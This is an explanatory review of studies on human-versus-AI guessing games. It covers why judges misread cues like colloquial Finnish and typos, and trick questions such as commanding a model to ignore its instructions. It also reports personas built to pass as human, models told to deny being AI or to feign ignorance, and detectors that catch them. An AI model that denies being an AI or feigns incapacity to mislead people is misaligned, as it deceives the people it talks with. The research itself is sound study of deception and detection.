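When judges relied on language, their wrong guesses outnumbered their right ones by 20 over 58 rounds, whereas on all other grounds combined they had 16 more right guesses than wrong over 120 rounds. The categories are rough, because the two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the rounds and settled those by discussion. Even so, the result for language is too poor for guessing to explain. Very few judges compared an answer with earlier ones, although a long game should help them by allowing such comparisons.

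Everyday spoken Finnish, or *puhekieli*, misled judges the most. Sixteen judges cited it in 23 rounds, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. In one round, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give to their ten-year-old selves. One answer said not to worry so much about what other people think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as the human, although it was less specific, because it lacked a comma and used a colloquial verb form.

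Colloquial language was an informative clue, but the judges drew the wrong conclusion from it. The opposite conclusion would have been right 15 times and wrong twice. The prompt told the machine to write like a young person typing quickly on a phone. The human witnesses had no such instruction, and may have written more carefully than usual because they were taking part in a university study. Without these 23 rounds, the judges would have had 64 correct answers and 55 incorrect ones, slightly better than guessing, so this mistake accounts for much, but not all, of their poor performance.

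The judges had some reason to trust language. It had been the most accurate clue in earlier imitation games, where people pretended to belong to a group that wasn't their own, because the pretenders made small errors of style. Language models have different weaknesses. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

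Judges who asked at least once about personal experience or physical surroundings were less confident in their final verdicts. Judges reached better verdicts through personal questions than through language, but apparently found the personal questions less conclusive.

### Shared mistakes and how to exploit them

The Finnish judges shared a mistake, and an earlier study had found many like it. Besides the experiment with dating profiles, Jakesch and colleagues ran two others with profiles of Airbnb hosts and freelance workers, using imitations by GPT-2 or GPT-3. In all three, participants did little better than guessing, but they agreed with each other more often than chance would produce. They must have been following some of the same rules, which were largely wrong.

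To find the rules, the researchers compared the features that made people suspect AI with the features that actually went with AI.

| Feature of the text | Judges took it as a sign of | Actually went with |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical problems | AI | People |
| Long words | AI | People |
| Unusual word pairs | AI | People |
| Contractions such as "I'm" | People | AI |
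| "I", "me" and "my" | People | Neither |
| Mentions of family | People | Neither |

Most of these effects on judgement were small. Nonsense, for example, raised the odds that a judge would suspect AI by about 10%. But the mistakes cancelled what judges gained from the good clues. Someone who looked only for nonsense and repetition would have been right 58.8% of the time.

Jakesch and colleagues then tested whether they could use programs to exploit these rules. They trained the programs to predict which texts people would take for human writing, used the same language models to generate many profiles, and kept the top fifth by predicted likelihood of being judged human. New participants judged these selected texts to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary AI texts and 51.7% for texts by real people. One selected profile described a freelancer as a mother of three and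 grandmother of two who loved telling stories.

The language models hadn't improved between the ordinary texts and the selected ones. The gain came entirely from knowing what readers believed, so a higher judged-human rate doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate could have a similar explanation, since Jones and Bergen chose the persona that had done best with earlier judges. But the profile experiments involved reading, not conversation, and a judge who can ask questions can at least look for clues other than the ones the machine was set up to give.

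### How a clue stops working

A clue is useful only if people and machines differ in how often they show it. Suppose 60% of people make a typo in a short chat but 10% of machines do (both figures are invented). A judge who answers "human" whenever there is a typo, and "machine" otherwise, will be right about 60% of the people and 90% of the machines. With equal numbers of each, the judge will be right 75% of the time.

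Now suppose somebody tells the machines to make typos, and 60% of them do. The same rule is correct for 60% of the people but only 40% of the machines, or 50% overall, which is no better than guessing. If 90% of the machines make typos, the rule is right only 35% of the time, because typos are now more common among the machines than among the people. This happens even though the judge is as attentive as before and the human witnesses haven't changed. Colloquial Finnish seems to have become a misleading clue in the same way.

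Slang may no longer suggest that a player is human. *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) used the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games to estimate which traits were associated with people and which with machines. Short, casual replies pointed most strongly to a person, followed by typos and uneven punctuation. Idiomatic phrasing pointed to a machine, and slang did too, though only slightly. The persona prompt had included an instruction to use slang. The estimates apply only to these games, and each one controls for the other traits, so they don't show that slang by itself identifies a machine.

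Hasan and colleagues then turned the estimates into a score and used it to train seven language models towards higher-scoring conversations. The model they examined most closely changed most in giving shorter, more casual replies, the trait that had pointed most strongly to a person. When people chatted with two chatbots side by side, they more often found a model trained this way more human. These participants only compared machines, so the experiment doesn't show how the trained model would do against a person. It does show that someone with old transcripts can automatically turn the best clues into training targets.

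Some clues are easy to remove. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell real group discussions from AI-generated ones, and 82.5% of those who explained their choices mentioned style. Some complained that the AI's answers were too long. Segersven and Henttonen addressed length with one line in the prompt. In the group chats that Yan and colleagues studied, people who suspected a teammate of being an AI used words such as "fast", "quick" and "script", and they were less likely to suspect teammates who took longer to reply. Speed was only weakly related to whether a teammate was an AI, and designers of guessing games already disguise it by delaying the machine's messages.

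### Why judges are slow to catch up

People mostly learn what AI is like from assistants that aren't designed to pass as human. Jannai and colleagues found that players based many of their tactics in *Human or Not?* on limitations they had noticed in popular AI tools. A machine with a persona is designed not to show those limitations. Outside a game, someone who mistakes a machine for a person usually never finds out, so people remember the machines that were easy to spot.

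The case of grammar suggests that people's beliefs about clues change. In the profile experiments, which used models from before ChatGPT, participants took grammatical problems as a slight sign of AI. In 2023, after millions of people had seen ChatGPT's polished prose, AI21's players tended to take mistakes as a sign of a person. That was reasonable given ChatGPT's writing, but AI21 had told some of its bots to misspell words. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students looking for AI players in a group game often voted out classmates who spelled correctly. "Kids don't use grammar when typing," one explained. These studies involved different people and tasks, so they can't establish a trend, but in each case people trusted a rule about grammar that misled them.

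Telling judges whether they were right doesn't necessarily help. Jakesch and colleagues gave half the participants in the freelancer experiment the correct answer after every judgement, and they did no better than the others. Each participant rated only 12 texts, which is very little practice, and someone who learns that a judgement was wrong still doesn't know which clue led to the mistake.

The evidence on whether experience with AI helps people tell humans from machines is mixed. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy, and Yan and colleagues found no reliable link with scores on an AI literacy test. But in *Human or Machine?* (2026), a guessing game with spoken conversations, the participants most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. None of the speech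 systems in that game passed, so they still had flaws that experienced listeners could recognise. Experience may help only while machines have flaws that people have learned to notice.

The middle-school students did learn as they played, and reported paying less attention to spelling and more to what the AI players talked about. The AI repeated itself, brought up the students' hobbies unprompted and seemed to know only what the students had told it. One student recommended accusing other players openly, because the AI rarely accused anybody. That clue worked in the students' game, but it would have failed against AI21's bots Maria and Henry, which were already instructed in 2023 to confront any partner they suspected of being a bot.

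## Do trick questions expose the machine?

Slang, typos and rudeness stop working as clues once somebody instructs the machine to use them. Some judges therefore say something that a person and a language model should handle differently, then watch the reaction. Researchers call this adversarial questioning.

### Why a trick might work

Some judges try commanding the model to drop its instructions or its character. A language model receives its designer's instructions and the judge's messages as one long text, and its developers have trained it to do what people ask, so the judge's command can compete with the instructions to play a character. A human witness has no hidden instructions to drop and would probably find the message puzzling or funny.

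Others ask for something that developers train commercial models to refuse, such as offensive language or advice on breaking the law. A careful, evasive refusal can sound like an assistant. A person is more likely to laugh, swear or play along.

Players can try to expose a bot by switching languages, because models are trained on text in many languages. AI21 told some of its bots to play characters who knew only English. Jannai and colleagues report that when players switched languages, these bots could understand and answer correctly while still claiming to know only English.

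Spelling and counting tasks can be hard for models because they take in text in chunks that often span several letters. A model can write a fluent paragraph about a word and still have trouble spelling it backwards.

Finally, some judges say something odd, such as an invented word or random keystrokes. Jones and Bergen suggest that this may push a model outside the kinds of conversation it normally handles. In a side-by-side game, the judge can send the same nonsense to both witnesses and compare their replies, without having to guess how a person would react.

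### How the tricks did in the games

In the five-minute side-by-side games, judges picked the human 53% of the time. They were most accurate in games where they made odd remarks or gave the model commands, but few judges tried either. Both results pool all six machines, including ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona, so it isn't clear that the tricks worked against GPT-4.5 with its persona, the machine judges had the most trouble identifying.

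A trick can also accompany a correct verdict without causing it. In their 2023 game, Jones and Bergen found that judges who accused the witness of being a machine were often right, but thought these judges had probably made the accusation because they already correctly suspected a machine. Judges may likewise use a command aimed at the model to confirm what earlier answers suggested.

*Human or Not?* provides much more data on requests that a model would refuse. Jannai and colleagues found 32,000 chats in which a player made one. These players caught 64.9% of bots, compared with 60% for all players, and recognised 74.8% of people, compared with 73%. That gives a d' of about 1.05, compared with 0.87 for all players. In a side-by-side game, this difference would raise accuracy modestly, from about 73% to 77%.

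Players who were rude had a d' of 1.06, so the requests worked no better than rudeness. The two groups probably overlap, because one of these requests is asking a partner to use offensive language. AI21's software also ended the chat whenever its filter flagged a player's message, so the bots may never have answered the most extreme messages.

The requests did more to show that the player who made them was human. Human partners recognised these players as human 85.1% of the time, 12 points above the average. A human witness in a side-by-side game could use the same tactic to convince the judge. The tactic would stop working if designers told their machines to make such requests too and the machines complied.

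Even when a bot gives itself away, the judge may still take it for a human. When AI21's bots used phrases typical of an AI language model, players identified them as bots only 67.9% of the time. Many people in that game were pretending to be machines, so such a phrase might have come from a person joking.

The Finnish judges' best identification ratio, 0.29, came from the 24 rounds in which they relied on the known strengths and limits of language models. Segersven and Henttonen report a p-value of 0.059, so luck alone would produce a result at least this far from zero about 6% of the time. One of the paper's tables labels the result significant, although it narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.6, so the technical approach may be no better than asking about personal experience.

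The 24 rounds may also include some without trick questions, because Segersven and Henttonen sorted rounds mainly by the judge's reason for the verdict. A round in which the judge asked something ordinary and noticed a typically machine-like answer could fall into the same group.

### Can a single question settle it?

A good enough trick question would make the rest of the conversation unnecessary. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Bot or Human?*, looked for such questions to replace CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. They devised some tasks that are easy for people but hard for models, and others that are the reverse.

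Ten people answered ten questions of each type. They had 10 seconds for each question, or 30 for the random edits and the picture tasks, which used ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters). The researchers gave GPT-4 the same kinds of questions and asked for an answer alone, for step-by-step analysis first, or for a computer program that would solve the problem.

| Task | People | GPT-4, answer only | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-4, writing code |
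|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a string | 100% | 21% | 33% | 100% |
| Respell a word using a substitution rule | 100% | 8% | 56% | 100% |
| Make random edits to a string | 100% | 6% | 13% | 100% |
| Count the islands on a small map | 100% | 7% | 10% | 100% |
| Find an object in ASCII pictures | 100% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Turn ASCII pictures upright | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Match a cropped piece of an ASCII picture | 94% | 25% | 27% | 0% |
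| Recall long lists or obscure facts | 6% | 99% | 99% | not given |
| Multiply four-digit numbers | 2% | 99% | 99% | not given |

A question from the substitution task can expose GPT-4 or be useless, depending on how the same model is set up to answer. Suppose a judge asks one such question and guesses "machine" whenever the reply is wrong. With equal numbers of people and machines, the judge would be right 96% of the time if GPT-4 gave only an answer, 72% if it worked step by step, and 50%, no better than chance, if it wrote code.

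Nobody appears to have published a retest of these nine tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. The four that GPT-4 solved by writing code probably no longer expose a current model that can run programs. In 2023 a person had to tell GPT-4 to write the code, but current models can decide to do so themselves. Wang and colleagues warned that this might happen. If the model in a game has no such tools, one of these questions might still expose it, though newer models are also better at working through a problem in steps.

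The picture tasks stayed difficult for longer. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which can process images, and it could handle only the simplest of them. It's hard to say whether a current model would fail these tasks, since it could in principle write code to turn the characters into an image and examine it.

The picture tasks would be no use in most guessing games anyway. Each picture was 64 characters wide and 64 high, or 4,096 characters. With a limit of 300 characters per message, a judge would need 14 messages to send one picture, more than a typical judge sent even in the 15-minute games.

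People might also do worse in a real chat than in the experiment. The ten participants had agreed to answer test questions, while a stranger asked to count letters might guess, make a joke or refuse. Making the questions harder for machines can also make them too hard for people. Wang and colleagues considered puzzles that require working out a pattern from a few examples. Models often failed these, but the researchers thought the puzzles might be too difficult for the general public.

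### Teaching the machine to fail

A machine can counter questions about obscure facts and difficult sums more simply, by pretending not to know the answers. If GPT-4 answered honestly, a judge who said "machine" after every correct reply would be right about 96% of the time. If it always said it didn't know, the same judge would miss every machine and still mistake 6% of people for machines, so the judge's accuracy would fall to 47%.

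AI21 was already using this defence in May 2023, the month *Bot or Human?* first appeared. Maria and Henry refused factual questions and were bad at maths. Jones and Bergen's most successful character of 2023 was also bad at maths, readily admitted to not knowing much, and knew nothing about other languages. ChatGPT suggested similar defences when Segersven and Henttonen asked it for a prompt. Its character could answer evasively, didn't know everything, and was supposed to avoid understanding things too quickly or too perfectly.

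Pretending not to understand a language is hard for a machine. People who don't know a language can't react to the meaning of a message in it, but a machine has to keep everything it has understood out of its reply. This may be why speaking a language other than English was among the most successful tactics in Jones and Bergen's 2023 game, despite the instructions. The tactic is less helpful when the human witness also speaks the language or uses a translation program.

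Instructions can't give a model a skill it lacks, but a model told to play a bored, sarcastic character can refuse to spell a word backwards, as a real person in that mood might. Judges in 2023 often cited a witness's unwillingness to cooperate as a reason to think it was human. Refusing everything is risky, though, because judges in the later side-by-side games were especially accurate when they based their verdict on how a witness handled questions.

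"Are you an AI?" is the most obvious question to ask the witness and one of the easiest to defend against. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, put this question to language models in thousands of wordings and situations. The best-performing models in the main comparison identified themselves as AI in 52%–78% of cases when playing a role, such as a customer service agent. When the researchers added one sentence telling the models never to do so, the range fell to 3%–27%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified itself as AI in nearly 90% of cases without any role, but in under 5% with the extra sentence.

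In the main comparison of text models, the wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in whether a model admitted to being an AI, while the choice of model accounted for 18%. A judge who gets a denial might therefore do better to rephrase the question, although the models in that comparison weren't instructed to deny being an AI.

### Good questions or good judges?

Jones and Bergen say it isn't clear whether odd remarks and commands work or whether the judges who use them are skilful in other ways. In their 2023 game, judges who said they knew more about language models were more accurate, and so were those who had played more games. If these judges also tried unusual tactics more often, the tactics would seem more effective than they are. But self-reported knowledge didn't consistently predict accuracy in the later side-by-side games, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation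 there.

*RealityTest* also gives a reason to doubt that these tricks are a sign of expertise. The study described everyday situations to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. About 31% of the responses were direct questions, and 10.7% asked the partner to do something that might separate a person from a machine. Only 3.2% tried to exploit a known weakness of AI systems, for example by commanding the model to ignore its instructions. People with more experience of AI used such exploits less often and asked directly more often. But participants were describing what they would do, not trying to win a game, so the study can't show who would have been the better judge.

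In the Finnish test, half of the 36 judges relied on technical clues at least once, but usually in only one round. The result for these clues therefore doesn't come from one or two experts who used them throughout.

If judges succeeded largely by choosing the right questions, people who only read the transcripts should do much worse. Rathi, Bergen and Jones tested this in *Judging the Judges* with two groups of undergraduates from the same population. Those who asked their own questions were right 64% of the time and those who read the transcripts 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the readers also saw the replies to any trick questions the original judges had asked. The result suggests that most judges gained little from choosing their own questions, perhaps because they chose ordinary ones, though better questions might still help.

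Jones and Bergen propose testing whether people can learn the successful tactics. Researchers could randomly assign some judges to use a particular trick and let the others choose their own methods. If the first group did better, that would show the trick helps ordinary judges, which the existing correlations cannot show. The machine's designers could then read the transcripts and change its instructions before a second round. If the advantage disappeared, the trick would have depended on a weakness that nobody had yet fixed. Judges who could still identify the machine by inventing new questions would have a more lasting skill.

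The record suggests that particular questions don't stay useful for long. In 2023, questions about human experiences were among those associated with the most accurate verdicts, but in the later side-by-side games they were among the least effective. Both the machines and the format had changed, so it isn't clear which was responsible.

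## Do judges fail because nothing gives the machine away?

When a judge can't spot the machine, the text may contain nothing that reveals who wrote it, or the judge may have overlooked or misinterpreted signs that are there. The verdicts look the same either way. Judges who miss signs might learn to see them, or could use software that detects them, but no training can help if the text contains none.

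Zhao and colleagues call the first case a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. They measured the two separately and also checked whether judges know how they reach their verdicts.

### One story, two answers

The texts in the study were answers to the Strange Stories, a psychological test of how well people understand what others think and intend. Each story involves something like a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and ends with an open question about a character's thoughts or actions. Zhao and colleagues used answers that people and GPT-4 gave to eight stories, then repeated the study with GPT-5 and new human answers.

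The study kept only fully correct answers. GPT-4 got 119 of its 120 answers right, while people got only 295 of 400 right, so a judge could otherwise often have identified the person by looking for a mistake.

Each of the 3,824 human judges read one story and two answers to it, one by a person and one by a model. Half of them had to find the human answer and the other half the AI answer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged the pairs that contained their own answers, making as many judgements as the people did.

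Judges couldn't ask questions, and the models weren't instructed to pass as human, so the study is further from Turing's game than a live chat is. But because the texts were fixed, the researchers could measure what was in them.

### What the text gave away

To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting things into two groups. They scored every answer on 12 features, including length, typos, punctuation, repetition and level of detail, and calculated how the two answers in each pair differed. In outline, the method gives each difference x a weight w, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

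P(first answer is human) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂))

A feature that doesn't help to separate people from machines gets a weight near zero.

This simple classifier was correct on 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of those with GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typos. GPT-5's answers were much closer to people's in length, but they had denser punctuation and still had fewer typos.

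Scores this high show that the answers contained plenty of signs of whether a person or a machine wrote them. A low score wouldn't have proved that such signs were absent, because a classifier that looks at 12 features can miss a thirteenth.

The classifier also had an advantage over the human judges because it learned its weights from pairs with known authors, while each person saw only one pair and had no examples to learn from.

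### What readers made of it

| Judge | Author of the AI answers | d' when finding the AI | d' when finding the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

Even a judge who never made a mistake would reach a d' of only about 2.56, because Zhao and colleagues calculated d' for each pair of answers from just four judgements in each order and adjusted perfect scores to keep it finite. On that scale, people were right roughly 76% of the time when looking for GPT-4's answer and 72% when looking for the human one. With GPT-5, the figures were about 65% and 55%. GPT-5 itself was right about 90% of the time, close to the classifier's 92.5%.

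People did much worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4, although the classifier's accuracy fell by only six points. They had relied mainly on length, which worked very well for spotting GPT-4 but poorly for GPT-5. Many still took the longer answer to be the machine's and made little use of punctuation and typos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were following rules they had learned from older chatbots. In *A moral Turing test*, length and typos also influenced the guesses of people who read written justifications for moral and other choices. These people were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time.

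The two columns of the table give separate evidence of a readout failure. Each pair contains one human and one AI, so finding either one identifies the other, and the judges saw the same pairs for both questions. The text held the same information about who wrote it each time, yet people did better when they looked for the AI. Side-by-side guessing games usually ask judges to pick the human, which was the harder question here. Researchers could test whether it is also harder in a live game by changing one line of the instructions.

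As a judge, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, whether it was asked to find the AI or the human. This explains its scores, since GPT-4 had also written the longer answers, so the choice was usually right when it was looking for the AI and wrong when it was looking for the human.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how closely judges' use of the features matched the classifier's. They worked out the weights that best predicted the judges' choices and compared them with the weights that best predicted the true author. If e is the list of weights for the true author and r the list for the judges' choices, then

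alignment = (e · r) / (|e| |r|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two weights for each feature and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the size of each list, so that only the pattern of the weights affects the score. Scores run from 1, for judges who weigh everything in the right proportions, to −1, for judges who have everything backwards. If typos are the only real clue, judges who use them correctly but give twice as much weight to length score 1/√5, or about 0.45.

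People's alignment fell from 0.78 with GPT-4 to 0.62 with GPT-5 when they looked for the AI, and from 0.70 to 0.35 when they looked for the human. GPT-5 scored 0.92 on both tasks.

A second measure, overlap, doesn't depend on whether a judge takes a feature as a sign of a person or of a machine. When GPT-4 looked for the human answer, its overlap was 0.84 but its alignment was −0.76, because it used the right clue but was wrong about which of the two it indicated. The Finnish judges who trusted colloquial language made the same kind of mistake.

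### Could judges explain their choices?

After choosing, every judge explained the decision in writing. GPT-4o sorted the explanations by feature, and the researchers checked a tenth of its work by hand. They could then compare the clues judges mentioned with the clues that predicted their choices.

With GPT-4's answers, the alignment between people's explanations and their choices was 0.64 when they looked for the AI and 0.62 when they looked for the human. GPT-5's alignment was only 0.30 on both tasks. For example, it described detail, readability and an analytical tone as signs of AI, but tended to choose answers with more of these qualities as human. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people read the clues less well than GPT-5 but can explain their choices better.

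That conclusion is stronger for people as a group than for any one person, because each person made only one choice and the figures are averages. If half the judges went by length but said they looked at typos, and the other half did the reverse, the average explanation would match the average choice perfectly, even though every judge was wrong about their own reasons. GPT-5's figures come from many runs of a single model, so they come closer to testing whether a judge's explanations match its own choices. The same caution applies to the reasons judges give in live chats.

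### Signs in the chats that fooled people

Zhao's study doesn't settle whether machines with a persona also give themselves away, because its models weren't posing as humans. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software on transcripts of Jones and Bergen's five-minute side-by-side games. For each of 557 pairs of chats, the software had to pick the one with a human witness. The table compares its accuracy with that of the original judges, who had asked the questions.

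| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89% | not given | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero is a commercial AI detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, such as how predictable each word is from the words before it. A persona barely affected its accuracy. It had trouble only with ELIZA, which it identified 59% of the time, because ELIZA's stock replies lack those patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time.

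So the machines with personas did leave traces in their messages, even in games where most judges took them for people. That rules out a complete failure of encoding. The judges weren't necessarily careless, because a person can't calculate the probability of each word while chatting. In Zhao's terms this would be a failure of readout, but practice couldn't easily correct it. Typos and dense punctuation are different because anybody can see them.

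The traces went beyond vocabulary. A small language model trained on full transcripts reached 78% accuracy, while a classifier that only counted the witnesses' words in the same games did no better than guessing, at 47%.

Claude and GPT-5.5 had much more trouble with personas than GPTZero did. Claude was right in 59% of the roughly 270 pairs with personas and GPT-5.5 in 58%, which is probably better than guessing, but not by much. The human judges were right in 40% of these pairs, so reversing their verdicts would have given 60%, about the same as Claude. The difference between the witnesses apparently affected people as strongly as it did Claude, but they usually took it as a sign that the machine was the human.

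Hager and colleagues point out that the best software judges are newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on text from those models. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 might therefore be easier for them to identify than a model released this month.

### Why some machine judges do worse than people

GPT-5, GPTZero and Claude Opus 4.6 all beat people, but in other studies AI judges did far worse than people. In the spoken test *Human or Machine?*, people judged 73% of the recordings correctly, while nine AI models averaged 45%. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%.

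The mix of recordings explains much of why the models averaged below 50%. Two-thirds had a machine speaker, either a voice assistant in conversation with a person or a synthetic voice reading a script. Always answering "human" would therefore have scored 33%, and always answering "machine" 67%.

GPT-4o's audio version scored 41% because it called nearly everything human. It recognised 96% of the conversations between people, but also labelled as human 73% of those with a voice assistant and all but one of the 144 scripted recordings. Across all the machine recordings, its d' was about 0.7, slightly above Gemini's 0.6, even though it scored 22 points lower. Human judges had a d' of about 1.2. The other seven models had values between about −0.4 and 0.1, so they could hardly tell people from machines, whatever their bias.

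The recordings contained usable signs. The researchers trained one of the weak models, Qwen2.5-Omni, to rate 18 qualities of speech and conversation, such as rhythm, filler words and excessive agreement. A simple classifier then combined the ratings into a verdict. The model scored 42% before training, and the new judge scored 96%. It also identified 93% of the scripted recordings, though its training data included none of that kind. As with people and GPT-5's punctuation, the problem was interpreting the signs.

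In October, *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reported that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. The bias towards "human" may also explain this result. A judge that called everybody human would have found none, so we can't tell much about the chatbots' skill unless we also know how often they recognised people.

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues put 17 people and 19 AI agents into anonymous chat rooms. They talked in groups of four for three minutes, and then everyone, including the AI agents, had to say who was human. People were 72% accurate and the AI agents 47%.

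It isn't clear what the 72% counts. In the paper's text, an answer counts as correct only if it names every human in the room and nobody else, which a random guess would achieve one time in eight. A caption, however, describes the accuracy of labels for individual participants. People found 66% of the humans, but half of the participants they named as human were bots. If the 72% counts individual labels, somebody who labelled everyone a bot would also have scored 72%. Even so, people would have named 66% of the humans and only about 25% of the bots, which gives a d' of about 1.1.

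The AI agents in these rooms missed some obvious signs. People averaged 5.3 words per message, while the agents wrote more than three times as many, sent more messages and made fewer spelling mistakes. But all the agents ran on small open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In *Inverse Turing Bench*, where every model judged the same transcripts, accuracy ranged from 40% for GPT-3.5 to 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of model can therefore explain much of the disagreement between studies about whether AI judges well.

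Training on labelled examples also matters. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The tests covered conversations and tasks such as captioning pictures, associating words and naming the objects in an image. Most of the AI judges were simple classifiers trained on labelled examples.

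In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a 2025 preprint by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, people who read conversations correctly identified 66% of the human speakers and 47% of the machines (d' of about 0.34). A classifier correctly identified 65% of the human sentences and 67% of the machine ones (d' of about 0.83), even though it saw one sentence at a time and people saw the whole conversation. The classifier also beat people at judging captions, without seeing the pictures.

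Much of the classifier's advantage came from its training. When it judged conversations by machines it hadn't been trained on, it did slightly worse than people. When it got only as many examples as some human judges had received in a practice round, it did about as well as those judges. ChatGPT judged conversations poorly without an example, but after seeing one correctly labeled example, it identified 59% of the human speakers and 56% of the machines.

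The format also matters, because the bias that ruined GPT-4o's score on the recordings doesn't lower accuracy in a side-by-side choice. GPTZero classified 77% of the game transcripts correctly one at a time and 89% in pairs. If it had no bias, the conversion formula would predict about 86% in pairs from its 77% one at a time, so most of the improvement comes from the format.

### What live questions add

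Zhang and colleagues also had people question the machine themselves. In a phone app, a judge put the same questions to a person and to GPT-3.5, with a limit of 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. The judges identified the machine every time, even when the human witnesses tried to imitate a machine.

Live questioning can't fully explain the rise in accuracy from 57% among readers (the average of 66% and 47%) to 100%. The readers judged conversations on set topics, such as films and sport, between partners who weren't trying to unmask each other. In the app, judges chose their own subjects, and GPT-3.5 sometimes answered a personal or unsafe question by saying it was an AI. The length and timing of its replies may also have given it away, although the researchers had tried to disguise both. When they replaced it with a version of Llama 3 without safeguards, 28 people played 188 more games and were no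 longer always right.

These results complicate the separation between encoding and readout. The texts in Zhao's study existed before the judges saw them, so their information was fixed, whereas a live judge helps create the text. A question that exposes the machine adds to what is encoded, which also helps anyone who reads the transcript later. How much it helps them is uncertain. Readers did almost as well as the judges who had asked the questions in *Judging the Judges*, but they were less accurate than the judges in *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*. Such questions may also have contributed to GPTZero's 89%, since it comes from chats in which somebody was trying to catch the machine. Hager and colleagues warn that ordinary conversations may contain fewer signs.

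### Are some people reliably better?

Some people may be good at reading whatever signs exist. Zhao and colleagues found that people who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at finding GPT-5's answers. They also paid more attention to punctuation and typos, instead of treating length as a sign of AI. But they had no clear advantage at finding the human answer, or at either task when the model was GPT-4.

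The 33 AI experts whom Zhang and colleagues tested recognised more machine answers than other people did, and about as many human ones, so they weren't simply calling more answers machine-made. People more familiar with AI were also more accurate in the spoken test. In the TuringHotel rooms, 13 of the 17 people had a background in computing, so there were too few others for a comparison.

In Jones and Bergen's side-by-side games, however, age, knowledge of language models and chatbot use had no consistent effect on accuracy. One possible reason is that about half of those games involved a machine with a persona. Experience with ordinary chatbots may help people recognise one, as GPT-5 was in Zhao's study, but be little help when the machine imitates a slangy 19-year-old. Researchers could check this by analysing the games with and without a persona separately.

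Another possible reason is that the games were too few to reveal who was good at them. Each participant judged four rounds, and someone who tosses a coin four times will get every answer right with a probability of

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

If all 284 participants had been guessing, about 18 would have had perfect scores. The machines differed in difficulty, but if every judge had exactly the average chance against each one, a similar share, about one in 17, would have been right all four times. A perfect score is therefore no evidence of talent.

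Luck also hides differences between groups. Nobody has measured how much judges really differ, but suppose their true accuracy varies around 53%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Over four games, chance adds variation with a standard deviation of about 25 points, so only about a seventh of the variance in scores reflects skill. If knowledge of AI correlated at 0.5 with true skill, its correlation with the scores would be only about 0.19. Jones and Bergen's results make it unlikely that experience with AI was decisive in their games, but they can't rule out a moderate effect.

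To find reliably good judges, researchers would need many more games from each person. If 284 people guessed at random in 20 games each, about six would still get 15 or more right. With 40 games each, probably none would get 30 or more right, while someone whose true accuracy was 75% would reach that score more than half the time.

It is also unclear whether people can become good judges through practice. Zhang and colleagues gave some judges a training round in which they learned after each answer whether they were right. Their accuracy was slightly higher afterwards, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. The classifier had the same number of examples and did no better on conversations.

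## Does a score measure capability, deceptiveness or detection skill?

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. This could mean that the model is intelligent, that it is a skilled liar, or that people are poor at recognising machines. These explanations lead to different predictions. If the score measures capability, for example, it should rise with a machine's abilities and shouldn't depend much on who the judges are.

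### Does passing show that a machine can think?

Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think because he considered it "too meaningless to deserve discussion". The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that you could only be sure a machine thinks by being the machine, and that the same is true of other people. In practice we assume that everyone thinks, which Turing called a "polite convention". He expected most of Jefferson's supporters to accept the test if a machine could defend its sonnet under questioning as well as a good student, since the alternative was to doubt that other people think too.

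Turing meant this argument to apply only to machines that pass. He accepted that a machine might think but fail the game because it thinks very differently from a person. The argument also depends on judges asking searching questions. Judges in the five-minute side-by-side games seldom asked about knowledge or reasoning, so the machines rarely faced the kind of examination Turing had in mind.

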